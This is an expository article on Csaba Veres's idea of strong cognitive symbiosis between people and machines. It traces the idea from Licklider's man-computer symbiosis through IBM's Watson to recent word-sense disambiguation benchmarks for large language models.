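# Strong Cognitive Symbiosis: Designing AI Around Human-Machine Interaction

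## From man-computer symbiosis to cognitive computing

Strong cognitive symbiosis is a principle for designing computer systems in which a person and a machine each do part of a task, depend on each other, and exchange information throughout the work instead of only at the start and the end. Csaba Veres, of the University of Bergen in Norway, proposed the idea in *Strong Cognitive Symbiosis* in 2017. He thought computers had not begun to understand language or to reason roughly as people do, contrary to much of the publicity for the "cognitive computing" software that technology companies, above all IBM, were selling. He thought designers would do better to build around the known weaknesses of both people and machines.

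The word "symbiosis" came from J. C. R. Licklider, an American psychologist who later led the government project that grew into the Internet.

### Licklider's partnership

Licklider (1960) began *Man-Computer Symbiosis* with the fig tree. Only one species of wasp pollinates the tree, and the wasp's larva lives and feeds in the tree's ovary, so each needs the other. Licklider wanted human brains and computers to work together about as closely, but said that no example yet existed.

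Licklider wanted computers to help people while they were still working out what to ask, and to keep up with events. Computers of the day worked through problems that somebody had already stated in full, and a run stopped if it reached a case the programmer had not foreseen. To show why speed mattered, he imagined a commander trying to direct a battle with the machines of 1960. The commander would state the problem one day, spend the next with a programmer, and wait until the following week for 5 minutes of program assembly and 47 seconds of calculation. The battle would be long over before the computer produced a 20-foot sheet of numbers suggesting a tactic that still needed to be simulated.

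To find out how much a computer might help, Licklider looked for a study of how scientists spend their working hours. He found none, so he recorded his own in the spring and summer of 1957. About 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think: finding information, calculating, plotting graphs, and teaching an assistant to plot them. To compare six experiments on how well people understand speech against noise, he spent several hours converting the results into one form, because no two experimenters had measured the noise in the same way. He then saw what he needed in a few seconds. He was also somewhat embarrassed to notice how often he chose what to work on by whether the clerical work was feasible.

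This evidence is thin, as Licklider knew. He was the only subject, he called the sampling inadequate, and he gave up recording in the detail he had planned. The evidence also supports only the narrower claim that a scientist who spends his days plotting graphs needs a fast plotting machine. It doesn't show that he and the machine must depend on each other. Licklider's reason for wanting more was that nobody can foresee the order of the clerical steps, so the person has to be there to choose the next one as the results appear.

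Licklider then divided the work between people and computers. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses, ask the questions, fix the criteria and judge the results. They would also handle very improbable situations and step in where a program had no routine to apply. Computers would turn hypotheses into models and test them against data, run simulations, transform and plot figures, and evaluate proposed actions statistically when there was enough basis to do so. They would also do some diagnosis and pattern-matching, though he expected them to be clearly secondary to people in those tasks. The split reflected his view that people were slow and noisy but flexible, with many channels working in parallel, while computers were fast and exact but rigid, and could perform only one or a few elementary operations at a time. He acknowledged that in many operations the two contributions would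 blend so thoroughly that an analyst could hardly separate them.

Licklider thought language might be the most serious obstacle. People give one another goals, but a programmer in 1960 had to give a computer every step. His plans for better equipment included a writing surface that the person and the computer would share. The person would sketch a graph or write a symbol by hand, and the computer would put a precise version in the same place. The person could also correct the computer's data there. Marks that both partners can read and work on are also important in Veres's proposal.

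Licklider distinguished symbiosis from two other arrangements. In older man-machine systems, the person supplied the initiative, the direction and the standard of success, and the machinery merely extended an arm or an eye. Licklider called this "mechanically extended man", a term from J. D. North, and pointed out that it involves only one organism. Automation had since produced the reverse. Engineers tried to build fully automatic systems, fell short, and kept human operators for the functions they could not feasibly automate. Licklider suggested that North might call the results "humanly extended machines". The operators are there more to help than to be helped, and Licklider did not count such systems as symbiotic.

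That exclusion covers much software that involves a person. A symbiotic design gives the person a role from the beginning. On Licklider's account, someone who checks a program's output only because the program is not yet reliable enough to run alone is left over from an unfinished attempt at automation, and will have nothing to do once the program improves.

Licklider did not expect the partnership to last for ever. He thought it entirely possible that machines would eventually outdo the human brain in most of the functions then considered human. He noted that one program already proved theorems in plane geometry at about the pace of Brooklyn high-school students, and made similar mistakes. But he claimed there would be a long interim before machines took over. A study group on the Air Force's research problems had estimated that it would be 1980 before machines alone could do much thinking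 of military significance. That left 20 years, of which Licklider allotted five to developing symbiosis and 15 to using it, though he added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500".

Veres describes this more loosely, as a Defense Department prediction that machines could take over from human operators by the 1980s, and gives the interim as "between 10 and 500 years". These small differences matter to the argument. The study group was guessing when machines would first do a certain kind of military problem solving, which is less than replacing the operators. With "10 or 500", Licklider seems to put little weight on the 15-year figure, but he gave no reason to prefer the long end. His case for symbiosis holds for the interim, whose length he declined to predict.

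Others had similar ideas. W. Ross Ashby, a British pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), had suggested in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) that people might amplify intelligence artificially. Douglas Engelbart, who founded a research centre at the Stanford Research Institute to pursue this goal, wrote in 1962 of using technology to help a person understand a complex situation, find the factors that matter in it and solve the problem. Both wanted augmentation, in which a person does better with a machine than alone. This is a less demanding goal than symbiosis, since people can gain a great deal from a tool that does not depend on them.

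### Neo-symbiosis and IBM's instrumented room

In *Neo-Symbiosis* (2007), Douglas Griffith of the defence contractor General Dynamics and Frank Greitzer of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory write that Licklider did not use the word "symbiosis" again. They set out to revive it, but with one large change, because symbiosis suggests partners of equal standing and they wanted the human above the machine.

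Their reason was meant to hold however computing developed. Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus had argued that computers have permanent limits, in which case people must be in charge to work around them. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had argued that computers have unlimited potential, in which case people must be in charge to ensure their own survival. The human improves the result if the Dreyfuses are right, but may add nothing to it if Kurzweil is right, and would then stay in charge purely for safety. This safety argument is about control and doesn't support the claim that a person and a machine together will do a task well.

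Griffith and Greitzer divided work between people and computers using a distinction between two systems of thought that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman had adopted. System 1 is fast, automatic and intuitive; System 2 is slow, effortful and follows rules. Griffith and Greitzer left System 1 work, such as recognising patterns and noticing that a context has shifted, to people, and thought it was usually a mistake to give it to computers. Computers would support System 2 by searching, deducing, storing information and tracking hypotheses, and would check for errors that System 1 lets through. Their examples were the spelling checker, which makes up for memory lapses and typing slips, and Mendeleev's 1869 periodic table, whose gaps pointed to undiscovered elements.

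Griffith and Greitzer assigned recognition to people because programs had so far failed to match human expertise at it, but within a decade programs had become very good at recognising images. Their method of finding out where human thinking goes wrong and putting the machine's help there has lasted better than their list. They also set the demanding standard that human and computer together should perform better than either alone. As evidence they wanted measurements of performance, because favourable ratings from users give only weak support, but they had no such measurements of their own to report.

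*Symbiotic Cognitive Computing* (Farrell, Lenchner and colleagues, 2016) describes IBM Research's Cognitive Environments Laboratory in Yorktown Heights, New York. The researchers equipped this room with 25 displays, eight cameras, lapel and ceiling microphones, and depth sensors to follow people's positions and gestures. A software agent, Celia, transcribed meetings, fetched information when people asked for it, put it on the screens and answered aloud.

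They drew five principles from this work: context, connection, representation, modularity and adaptation. The system should keep track of who is present, what they are doing and what they have just discussed. It should connect people and software agents without putting a screen between the people. Its representations, the forms in which it records information, should give everyone a common basis for talking and acting. It should consist of largely independent components that both people and programs can use, and it should improve with use. The group reached these principles by reflecting on existing interfaces and their own experience in the room, and conceded that others might find a better set. Veres objects that the principles are not based on a theory of human thinking, so they give designers little guidance about where in a person's reasoning the machine should step in.

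One component of the room, a prototype the group built in 2014 and 2015 for strategists choosing companies to buy, came closer to mutual dependence than the rest. The group assumed that such strategists start with only a rough idea of what they want. The software represents their preferences as a probability distribution over the weights they might give to attributes such as revenue or number of employees. The distribution starts out very wide and narrows each time the strategists accept or reject a recommendation or answer a question about a trade-off. The software may then suggest dropping a company or an attribute from the comparison. It cannot narrow the distribution without the strategists' choices, and they find out what they care about by making those choices.

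More than 50 groups of executives had seen a demonstration of the room, but Farrell and colleagues had not formally evaluated it, so we don't know whether it improved anyone's decisions. They acknowledged its faults, including speech recognition that got only about 90 to 95 per cent of words right. At that rate, a 20-word command would contain one or two errors on average.

### Watson and the selling of cognitive computing

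Celia could pass questions on to Watson, the IBM system that in February 2011 had beaten Brad Rutter and Ken Jennings, two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) describes how it worked. Watson was not connected to the web during play. It used a stored collection of encyclopedias, dictionaries, news articles and other texts, as well as structured databases, which hold facts as explicit relations (such as one country bordering another) rather than as sentences.

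For each clue, Watson analysed the wording to identify the type of answer required, ran several kinds of search, and generated several hundred candidate answers. A quick filter left about 100. Watson then searched for evidence on each remaining candidate, and more than 50 scoring programs rated what it found. A statistical model trained on questions with known answers combined the scores into a ranking and an estimate of confidence. That estimate largely determined whether Watson pressed the buzzer.

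One of the team's examples is the clue "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974", for which a search finds the sentence "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974". A scorer that counts shared words rates Ford and Nixon almost equally, since both names appear in the sentence. A scorer that compares grammatical structure favours Nixon, because the clue asks who received the pardon. For a clue about the country that shares Chile's longest land border, search scores alone favoured Bolivia, because a border dispute had often been in the news, but geographical evidence helped to put Argentina on top. Databases helped with this kind of checking, but fewer than 2 per cent of clues had answers that Watson could simply look up in one.

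During a game, Watson was fully automatic, meaning that it went from input to result with no human step in between. It performed very well, but its methods hardly resembled how a person remembers a fact.

IBM's publicity made larger claims. In Scientific American's *Will IBM's Watson Usher in a New Era of Cognitive Computing?*, John Kelly, the director of IBM Research, called Watson "the very first cognitive system" and said that such systems "understand our human language". In *The Rise of Cognitive Business*, Kelly counted 28 Watson services, each representing "a different mode of thinking". GBH's *What machines can learn from people and we can learn from them* (2015) described a commercial in which Watson more or less tried to sing to Bob Dylan. Leaf (2016) reported in *IBM Watson* that by October 2016 the system was working for thousands of companies in at least 20 industries.

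Yet IBM did not present Watson as a replacement for people, so on this point the position Veres criticised was more moderate than it can appear. In *Smart Machines*, Kelly and Hamm (2013) claimed Licklider as a forerunner and denied that the goal was to replace human thinking with machine thinking. They expected people to contribute judgement, intuition and a moral compass, and machines to contribute memory and calculation. Kelly said much the same in *Computing, Cognition, and the Future of Knowing*, an article for the Computing Research Association. He wrote that cognitive computing involved neither sentience nor autonomy and that its purpose was to augment human ability.

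Both IBM and Veres wanted a partnership between people and machines, but they disagreed about what the machine could contribute. If Watson understands language, people can consult it much as they would a well-read colleague, and designers need not plan for a step where the machine must ask a person what a word means. Otherwise, that step may be exactly where a person belongs, and publicity claiming that Watson understands language discourages designers from building it.

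Researchers had used the phrase "cognitive computing" since the 1980s, before Watson existed, at first largely for work on neural networks. By 2017 neural networks were again behind many of the most admired results in AI. A neural network is a program made of many simple units, usually arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the products, and passes a simple function of the total to the next layer. To train a network to recognise dogs, a programmer supplies photographs labelled with the right answers. The training procedure compares the network's output with each label, works out how much each weight contributed to the error, and shifts every weight slightly to reduce it. After many repetitions the network can usually recognise dogs in photographs that were not in the training set. "Deep learning" is the same method with many layers.

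Nobody writes the steps a neural network takes to get from a photograph to an answer. In Watson, an engineer could identify the scorer that scored Nixon higher than Ford and change it, but a neural network has no such part, or at least none that its builders designed for a person to find.

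## What makes a symbiosis strong

People can work with a system like Watson, but the system does not depend on them. Veres wanted a definition of symbiosis for designs in which the person and the machine depend on each other, and he started from two dictionaries. Merriam-Webster's definitions cover any close association of two unlike organisms and any cooperative relationship. WordNet, a database of English word meanings, has a stricter definition, in which two species depend on each other and both benefit.

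Veres bases weak symbiosis on association, where the machine can communicate and cooperate at a level usually found only between people. Strong symbiosis is interdependence, meaning that "the machine could not operate at some level without the human interaction". He restates this as the human and machine sharing "some key aspect of computation and representation", which lets them exchange information "at an algorithmic level".

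Either of these statements can be true without the other. Two bookkeepers who work from one ledger share a representation and a way of calculating, yet either could keep the books alone. An old lift cannot run without its attendant, but the two share no computation. The statement about dependence mentions only the machine's need for the person. Elsewhere, Veres says interdependence means that there are functions neither party could perform without the other, so he presumably means the dependence to be mutual.

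Veres presents the distinction between strong and weak symbiosis as a version of the one between "strong" and "weak" AI, which the philosopher John Searle introduced in 1980. Strong AI is the claim that a suitably programmed computer literally has mental states. On the weak view, a computer is only a tool for stating and testing hypotheses about the mind more exactly. In both pairs, only the strong version makes a claim about inner workings. The parallel can otherwise mislead, because strong AI attributes a mind to the machine, whereas in a strong symbiosis the machine lacks something that the person supplies. A computer with full human understanding could talk to people as an equal and do the whole task without them, and its symbiosis with them would be weak.

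### The algorithmic level

The British neuroscientist David Marr gave the phrase "algorithmic level" a precise meaning. In *Vision*, Marr (1982) distinguished three levels at which one can describe an information-processing system. The computational level covers what the system computes and why. The algorithmic level covers the representations it uses and the steps it applies to them. The implementation level covers the physical medium that carries out the steps.

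A shopper adding up a bill with a pencil writes the prices in decimal digits, adds them column by column and carries the tens. An electronic till stores the prices in binary digits and follows different steps. Both compute the same sum, so they agree at the computational level but differ at the algorithmic level. Replacing the till's chip with gears that follow the same steps would change only the implementation. Representations and steps belong on the same level because each limits the other. For example, adding by columns and carrying doesn't work with Roman numerals such as XIX and XXIV.

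One of Marr's examples is the formula ∇²G ∗ I, which describes blurring an image slightly and then measuring how the rate of change in brightness varies around each point, a useful first step in finding edges. He believed that the retina does roughly this, at least in part, and Graham Nudd of Hughes Research Laboratories had built a silicon chip that does it too. Marr called the formula, the retina and the chip similar at the most general level of description. But this similarity is not enough for the chip to finish a computation that a retina has started.

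The levels are only partly independent. According to Marr, the task alone fixes the computational theory, while the algorithm depends on both that theory and the hardware. (An earlier version, in Marr's 1976 *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, had four levels, with a separate one for committing an algorithm to particular mechanisms.) The dependence on hardware matters for symbiosis because a designer can rewrite the software but can't change the brain, so most of the adjustments have to be made to the machine.

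A person and a machine exchange information at Marr's algorithmic level when they pass each other unfinished work in a form that both can compute with. Sending a question and getting back an answer is not an exchange at this level.

Veres does not cite Marr. He takes his vocabulary from the psychologists Gigerenzer and Hoffrage. Their 1995 paper *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* argued that nobody can judge whether the mind has a given algorithm without specifying the format of information the algorithm is designed to work on. Format and algorithm together make up Marr's middle level, so Veres's main use of "algorithmic level" agrees with Marr's. He uses the term more loosely in one passage, where interventions at the algorithmic level include altering an image slightly to make a neural network misclassify it. The attacker may study the network's workings to decide which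 pixels to change, but he changes only the input, not the network's representations or steps.

### Three criteria

Veres's text contains three tests of whether a symbiosis is strong. They need to be considered separately because a design can pass one and fail the others.

- **Dependence:** the machine cannot operate, at some level, without the person.
- **Joint accuracy:** neither would perform as accurately alone. Veres says this of his own software, in which people choose the intended meaning of a word and the computer stores and retrieves documents.
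- **Cognitive hypothesis:** the designers have a hypothesis about the algorithm the person will use to solve the problem, and choose the information and its form to suit that algorithm.

Dependence requires the person to do a step between the input and the result that the machine cannot do. If needing an input were enough, every program would qualify. Joint accuracy, which researchers who study human-AI teams call complementarity, concerns only the outcome. The cognitive hypothesis concerns how the designers arrived at the interaction, and it can be present even where there is no computer.

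### Ruth Day's medication list

Veres explains the cognitive hypothesis with two examples of representations that help people think. One presents medical statistics as counts of cases instead of percentages. The other is a medication schedule from research by Ruth Day, a psychologist at Duke University. Veres took it from Donald Norman's book *Things That Make Us Smart* (1993).

A physician listed six prescriptions for a patient, with entries such as "Inderal – 1 tablet 3 times a day" and "Lanoxin – 1 tablet every a.m." The patient had trouble remembering what to take, when, and whether he had already taken it. Day's *Comprehension of Prescription Drug Information* shows the same schedule as a matrix, with the drugs down the side, breakfast, lunch, dinner and bedtime across the top, and a tick for each dose. The patient made no further errors once he had the matrix.

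Because that was only one patient, Day also ran an experiment with young adults who were not patients. They studied either the list or the matrix and then answered questions. Half of each group could still see the schedule, and the rest had to rely on memory. Some questions were factual, such as how many Quinaglute tablets to take per day. Others required an inference, such as how many Inderal someone should take if they leave home in the afternoon and return at breakfast time the next day. The matrix group did better, most clearly on the inferences. The list group did worse even with the list in front of them, so memory can't be the whole explanation. On the travel question, seeing the list may have made answers worse, though that difference was not statistically significant.

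Marr's levels help explain the result. With the list, a reader must turn "3 times a day" into specific times, work out which fall within the trip, and count them. With the matrix, the reader finds the row and counts the ticks under the right columns. The matrix contains the same information but takes fewer steps to use. Day warns that no format is best for everything, and that a list may work well for remembering the names of the drugs. A designer therefore has to know what the person will be trying to work out.

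The effect also appears in older adults. Medical Xpress (2008) reported on a study by University of Illinois psychologists, led by Daniel Morrow, in which pairs solved medication problems more efficiently and accurately when they filled in a similar matrix of days and times.

Veres objects that nobody has explained the matrix's advantage in terms of precise cognitive processes. This is a little unfair to Day, whose group analyses a document using principles such as chunking (separating information into groups) and cognitive load (the number and difficulty of the mental operations a task takes), redesigns it accordingly, and tests both versions. But these principles predict only that the matrix will be easier, and Veres wants a hypothesis that sets out the steps a reader goes through.

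### Six hard cases

Suppose software draws Day's matrix from the doctor's prescriptions. It needs nothing from the patient, and it could also answer the travel question by itself. This design meets the cognitive hypothesis criterion but fails the other two. The same is true of the medical statistics example, since a computer can calculate the right probability without a doctor's help. Both examples Veres uses to explain strong symbiosis therefore lack the interdependence that defines it.

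A spelling checker, one of Griffith and Greitzer's examples, does somewhat better. Veres points out that the writer can accept a correction, ignore it or teach the program a new spelling. The program can flag an unknown word on its own, but only the writer knows whether an odd spelling is deliberate. Together they usually catch more errors, with fewer false alarms, than either would alone. The cognitive hypothesis is partly present. A checker that offers "phone" for "fone" is built on the assumption that people sometimes spell by sound, whereas one that only looks words up in a dictionary needs very few assumptions about how they spell.

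A neural network that learns from labelled photographs needs people to supply the labels, but once trained it runs without their help. Veres mentions a similar argument about Watson, that people had to choose its documents because it could not tell which ones were relevant to a given field. Labellers only supply the right answers, and nobody needs a theory of how they reached them. Joint accuracy is not the aim either, since the labellers and the finished network never work on the same case.

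A chatbot that answers questions is the clearest example of weak symbiosis. It communicates much as a person would, which is all that "association" requires, and it goes from question to answer with no human step in between. Depending on the task, the user and the chatbot together may or may not be more accurate than either alone. A user who breaks a problem into parts and corrects the chatbot's working at each stage moves partway towards a strong symbiosis, but the designers may have done nothing to encourage this.

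With a proof assistant, a mathematician writes a proof in a formal language and the software checks every step. Here, the user supplies the key intermediate claims and the software fills in the routine steps between them. The software would get stuck without those claims, and the user relies on its checking to catch slips. Both can read, change and build on the same formal statements, so they fully share a representation. The cognitive hypothesis is more limited. The designers assume that people are good at finding the key steps and careless with routine ones, but they base the formal language on the rules of logic, not on how mathematicians think. If another program finds the key steps instead, the proof assistant no longer depends on the user, even though it hasn't changed.

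The last example is a classifier that passes uncertain cases to a person. Out of 1,000 hypothetical cases, the classifier keeps 900 and gets 882 right. The person gets 90 of the other 100 right, for a total of 972. Working alone, the classifier would get 60 of those 100 right, for a total of 942, and the person would get 930 of the 1,000 right. The pair does better than either would alone, even though they exchange only unsolved cases. The classifier could have guessed on those cases, so it depends on the person only for accuracy, and its designers didn't need to know how the person decides.

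| Case | Dependence | Joint accuracy | Cognitive hypothesis | Strong? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling checker | Partly | Usually | Partly | Borderline |
| Medication matrix drawn by software | No | No | Yes | No |
| Person labelling training data | In training only | No | No | No |
| Chatbot answering questions | No | Varies | No | No, weak |
| Proof assistant, user supplies key steps | Yes | Yes | Partly | Nearly |
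| Classifier passing on uncertain cases | Only for accuracy | Often | No | No |

None of the six passes all three tests outright. The cognitive hypothesis is the most useful test. Verdicts on dependence and joint accuracy change whenever the software improves, even if the person and machine exchange information in the same way as before. The hypothesis is also the only one of the three that helps a designer decide what to build. Joint accuracy has to be measured afterwards, and dependence doesn't indicate which step to leave to the person or how to present it. A hypothesis about reasoning can also be tested early and with little effort, by giving people the same information in two formats, as Day did.

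A cognitive hypothesis isn't enough to define strong symbiosis, because a sheet of paper would then qualify. The idea also isn't unique to Veres. Griffith and Greitzer had already complained that developers build what they find cool and often never test it, and had argued that requirements should come from theory and data in cognitive science. Veres adds a demand for precision about the algorithm and the format it needs. The most workable reading of his proposal uses the cognitive hypothesis to guide a system's design and joint accuracy to check whether the design succeeded. Dependence then reflects what machines cannot yet do, and may not last.

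### Other definitions of human-AI symbiosis

The philosophers Furlanis and Cerovac (2025), in *Human-AI Political Symbiosis*, also distinguish weak from strong symbiosis, but they take the distinction from biology. In facultative symbiosis, organisms benefit from each other but could survive apart, while in obligate symbiosis they could not. Political symbiosis would therefore be strong only if neither people nor AI systems could survive and thrive as members of a liberal democracy without the other. On their account, AI could fail to survive because people can always decide to give it up. Furlanis and Cerovac classify most or all present cooperation as weak, but think that convincing fake video and text might soon make the strong form necessary.

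Furlanis and Cerovac require far more than Veres does, and they attribute the dependence to a different source, a worsening environment. A program that detects fake videos could therefore go from weak to strong without any change to its code. Their general account of symbiosis also requires, even in the weak form, that each partner augment the other and that the two be tightly coupled. Their own examples hardly meet these requirements. Glaze, for example, makes tiny changes to a picture so that AI models cannot learn to copy the artist's style. The artist clearly gains, but it is hard to see how the artist augments Glaze.

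Flemisch and Baltzer (2022), in *Are Rider-Horse or Centaurs intelligent Human Systems Integration?*, ask whether the partners could separate again, as a rider and horse can but the two halves of a centaur cannot. They point out that a reversible symbiosis can become irreversible. For example, people who wore wool and furs gradually lost their own fur, and in cold climates can no longer do without clothes. Satellite navigation is partly reversible, since heavy use can weaken a driver's ability to navigate without it. This exposes a gap in the dependence criterion. A driver who has forgotten how to navigate depends completely on the device, but because of a lost skill rather than a designer's effort to make the pair more accurate.

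*Cognitive Architecture for Co-Evolutionary Hybrid Intelligence* (Krinkin and Shichkina, 2022) sets the goal of people and machines learning from each other and developing together. The main requirement is compatibility at the level of cognitive functions, such as searching, classifying and translating. If a person and a machine can both perform a function, a suitable interface lets either take it over from the other. The system would monitor the person for fatigue and reassign work when necessary.

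Being interchangeable is nearly the opposite of depending on each other. In Marr's terms, Krinkin and Shichkina match a person and a program at the computational level, where both can "classify" without sharing any representation. But they give one example that is closer to Veres's idea, in which software finds statistically significant patterns that it cannot interpret. A person, who is weak at data analysis, interprets them and adds a new symbol to their shared vocabulary.

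The most recent of these accounts, Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *Position*, uses the term "symbiotic cognition" for a person and an AI system that acquire knowledge as one unit, doing complementary work under "reciprocal constraint". The person makes the judgements about values, the AI contributes probabilistic inference, and each limits the other. Constraint is weaker than dependence, since an auditor constrains an accountant who could do the accounts without one.

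Gutoreva and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has directly validated their framework and that its main concepts are hard to measure. They suggest tracking the mutual information between the person's decisions and the AI's over time, which is how much knowing one set of decisions reduces uncertainty about the other. But a person who always copied the AI's varied recommendations would score very high without constraining the AI at all. Their alternative is to measure how far the person's conclusions diverge from the AI's suggestions, which would expose the copying but not show whether the person had good reasons for diverging.

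### The extended mind and the human in the loop

Gutoreva and colleagues distinguish their idea from two older ones, and the same distinctions apply to Veres. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that things outside the head can be part of a person's thinking. The standard example is a notebook that someone relies on as memory. The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins described distributed cognition, in which the thinking belongs to a group of people and instruments, such as an aircraft crew and its cockpit controls.

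The extended mind thesis is a claim about where the mind ends, whereas strong symbiosis is a principle for dividing up a computation. A designer can follow that principle without deciding whether the software is part of anyone's mind. The notebook computes nothing and has no step that requires its owner's judgement. Day's matrix, written on paper, is much closer to the notebook than to a symbiotic partner. The one overlap between the two ideas is that both give a reason to care about the form information takes outside the head.

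"Human in the loop" is a much broader label for any system in which a person takes part, such as by approving a payment, correcting a transcript, labeling an image, or handling the cases a classifier passes on. Most such systems are what Licklider called humanly extended machines. In a strong symbiosis, when the machine hands over, the person can read and change its work so far, and the machine can continue from the changed version. A mathematician who rewrites an intermediate claim in a proof assistant is working this way. If a bank clerk can only approve or reject a program's loan decisions, the symbiosis is not strong, no matter how many decisions the clerk reviews.

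## The argument against relying on full automation, and its premise about language

A definition of strong symbiosis doesn't give anyone a reason to build one. If a machine could do the whole task by itself, leaving the person out would usually be simpler and cheaper. Veres had reasons for keeping the person, but he spread them across his 2017 paper without listing them. Put in order, they are:

1. Statistical learning does not give machines human-like understanding.
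2. Machines will therefore stay weak, for the foreseeable future, at some things that people do well.
3. People have known weaknesses that machines can cover.
4. Joining people and machines at those points achieves what neither achieves alone.
5. Overselling full automation crowds out designs of this kind.

Premises 3 to 5 depend on evidence about human reasoning, how well people and machines perform together, and the software market. Premises 1 and 2 are about machines, and Veres supported them mainly with examples from language.

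The step from premise 1 to premise 2 moves from a claim about how a machine works to a claim about how well it performs. At first Veres made this step cautiously. He wrote that if AI techniques and human thought differ fundamentally, we might expect the techniques to run into difficulties under some circumstances, and designers would benefit from knowing about them in advance. Later in the paper he concluded more firmly that AI would be limited for the foreseeable future, just as it was in Licklider's time.

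Language looked like a good place to find such a limit. People settle the meaning of an ambiguous word so quickly that they seldom notice the alternatives. Veres cites experiments by the psycholinguist David Swinney in which listeners settled on a meaning within three syllables of the information that determined it.

### Chomsky, Norvig and the green ideas

In May 2011 the linguist Noam Chomsky told a symposium at MIT that the statistical methods then popular in AI were useful engineering but could not reveal the causes of human thought and language. Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, replied that this was a false choice. According to Veres, Norvig thinks the hidden rules Chomsky proposes are a fiction, and that linguists should collect vast amounts of text and find the statistical models that fit it best.

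Chomsky and Norvig also disagree about evidence. Chomsky distinguishes competence, a speaker's unconscious knowledge of a language, from performance, what the speaker actually says and writes. Lapses of attention and limits of memory cause errors in performance, so Chomsky prefers to test a theory by making up sentences and asking speakers whether they are acceptable. Norvig thinks such judgements misrepresent how people use language.

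Chomsky's best-known example dates from 1957:

- Colourless green ideas sleep furiously.
- Furiously sleep ideas green colourless.

Both sentences are nonsense, but English speakers recognise only "Colourless green ideas sleep furiously" as grammatical. Chomsky argued that neither sentence, nor any part of one, had ever occurred in English, so any statistical model would have to treat them as equally remote from English.

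That is true of a model that only counts sequences of words. But a model can also group words that appear in similar contexts, and then "green ideas" gets some probability from other adjectives that have come before nouns. In 2000 the computer scientist Fernando Pereira showed that a statistical model of newspaper text made the grammatical sentence about 200,000 times more probable than its reverse. Norvig repeated the experiment on different text, in case the newspapers had quoted Chomsky's sentence, and got a similar result. He also found that both sentences were much less probable than ordinary ones, and concluded that grammaticality is a matter of degree.

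Veres answered with a thought experiment in which a future government of Chomsky's admirers orders every newspaper text to begin with "Furiously sleep ideas green colourless", to remind writers to be grammatical. The sentence soon becomes the more probable of the two. Veres thinks it would be no more grammatical than before, only "annoyingly omnipresent", so a theory that equates grammar with probability makes the wrong prediction.

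He is right that the two are different, but this doesn't show that a statistical model would fail to distinguish them. Printing one sentence everywhere makes that sentence more probable, but it barely raises the probability of "Angrily run clouds red silent", which has the same parts of speech in the same order. A model that works with classes of words could therefore distinguish a fixed phrase from a pattern that people use freely, much as English speakers do with "long time no see". A model that predicted the slogan at the top of every article would also be right about the newspapers. The thought experiment supports premise 1 if that premise is about what explains grammar, but it doesn't identify anything a machine couldn't do.

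### Three trips to the bank

Norvig's side succeeded at word sense disambiguation, which means choosing the meaning of an ambiguous word that fits the context. All the top contenders in a 2010 competition used statistical methods. If "stocks", "bonds" and "bank" occur in the same passage, for example, the subject is probably finance, so "bank" is unlikely to mean the side of a river and "stocks" is unlikely to mean an old instrument of punishment.

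Veres replied with examples of how neighbouring words can mislead. In the easy sentence, somebody plans to go to "the river bank" and picnic by the water. In a harder one, the person will go to "the riverside bank" and, "if the line isn't too long", picnic by a nearby water feature. "Picnic" and "water" still suggest sloping land. But "riverside" gives the bank's location, which suggests a bounded object, such as a building. Veres thought resolving such cases required a theory of how word meanings combine.

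He then changed "riverside" back to "river" but kept the queue. The sentence seems odd until we learn that the speaker's city has turned its neglected riverside into a business district where several banks have opened. The financial meaning is then clear at once, though the statistics of English have not changed. If enough residents talk about their river bank this way, the statistics will eventually reflect it. Veres concluded that "Statistics does not drive interpretation: interpretation drives statistics."

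This account of where text comes from is hard to dispute. People write down what they mean, and patterns appear in what they write. But an effect can be good evidence of its cause. A program can use patterns in text to infer what a writer meant, just as a doctor can infer an infection from the fever it causes.

A program that relies on fixed associations between "bank" and nearby words fails on the example of the new business district. The example is much less of a problem for a program that considers the whole passage, because it can use any text from which a reader would learn about the new branches. Even the fixed associations help somewhat here, since people queue at branches far more often than beside rivers.

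Veres did not report trying the sentences on any system, but his general assessment was fair for its time. Navigli (2026), in *Is Word Sense Disambiguation Dead in the LLM Era?*, recalls that systems struggled to reach even 70 per cent accuracy before neural networks changed the field.

### From 70 to 95 per cent

The improvement came from networks that represent a word differently in each context. One was BERT, which Google released in 2018. It turns each word in a sentence into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the words around it. Navigli cites a finding that, on average, a single fixed vector per word would account for less than 5 per cent of the variation in BERT's vectors for that word. Specialised systems built on such networks passed 80 per cent and then improved little.

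In the standard test, a system is given a sentence with one word marked and picks that word's meaning from those listed in WordNet. General-purpose language models at first did worse than specialised systems, but the best had caught up by 2025. In *Do Large Language Models Understand Word Senses?*, Meconi and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 performed on a par with the specialised systems.

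*English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) gives the scores from that study. GPT-4o scored 83.2 and ConSeC, a specialised system, scored 83.0. On a random sample of 400 of the items, a human expert scored 91.25 and GPT-4o scored 82.5. So in 2025 a human expert was still clearly better at the task Veres had chosen.

The next set of results removed most of it. Philippov and colleagues, several of whom work for Glite, a company building a dictionary for language learners, suspected that many of the models' remaining errors were errors in the answer key. They used a panel of AI systems, in which versions of GPT-5.5 had the deciding votes, to flag 363 doubtful items out of 4,917. Three professional lexicographers then judged these items independently, without knowing which meaning was in the key or which one any model preferred. If at least two of them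 chose the same meaning, it became the answer, and this changed 211 answers. Another 56 items dropped out because at least two lexicographers found no answer possible or all three disagreed, leaving 4,861 items in the corrected test, called lexEN.

The table shows the percentage of right answers when the researchers marked the same responses against three successive keys.

| System | Original key | Key as corrected in 2022 | lexEN key |
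|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 85.4 | 91.8 | 95.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 85.6 | 91.9 | 95.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.2 | 92.1 | 94.9 |
| ConSeC (specialised system) | 81.8 | 84.2 | 84.9 |
| Always choosing the commonest meaning | 58.9 | 61.3 | 61.6 |

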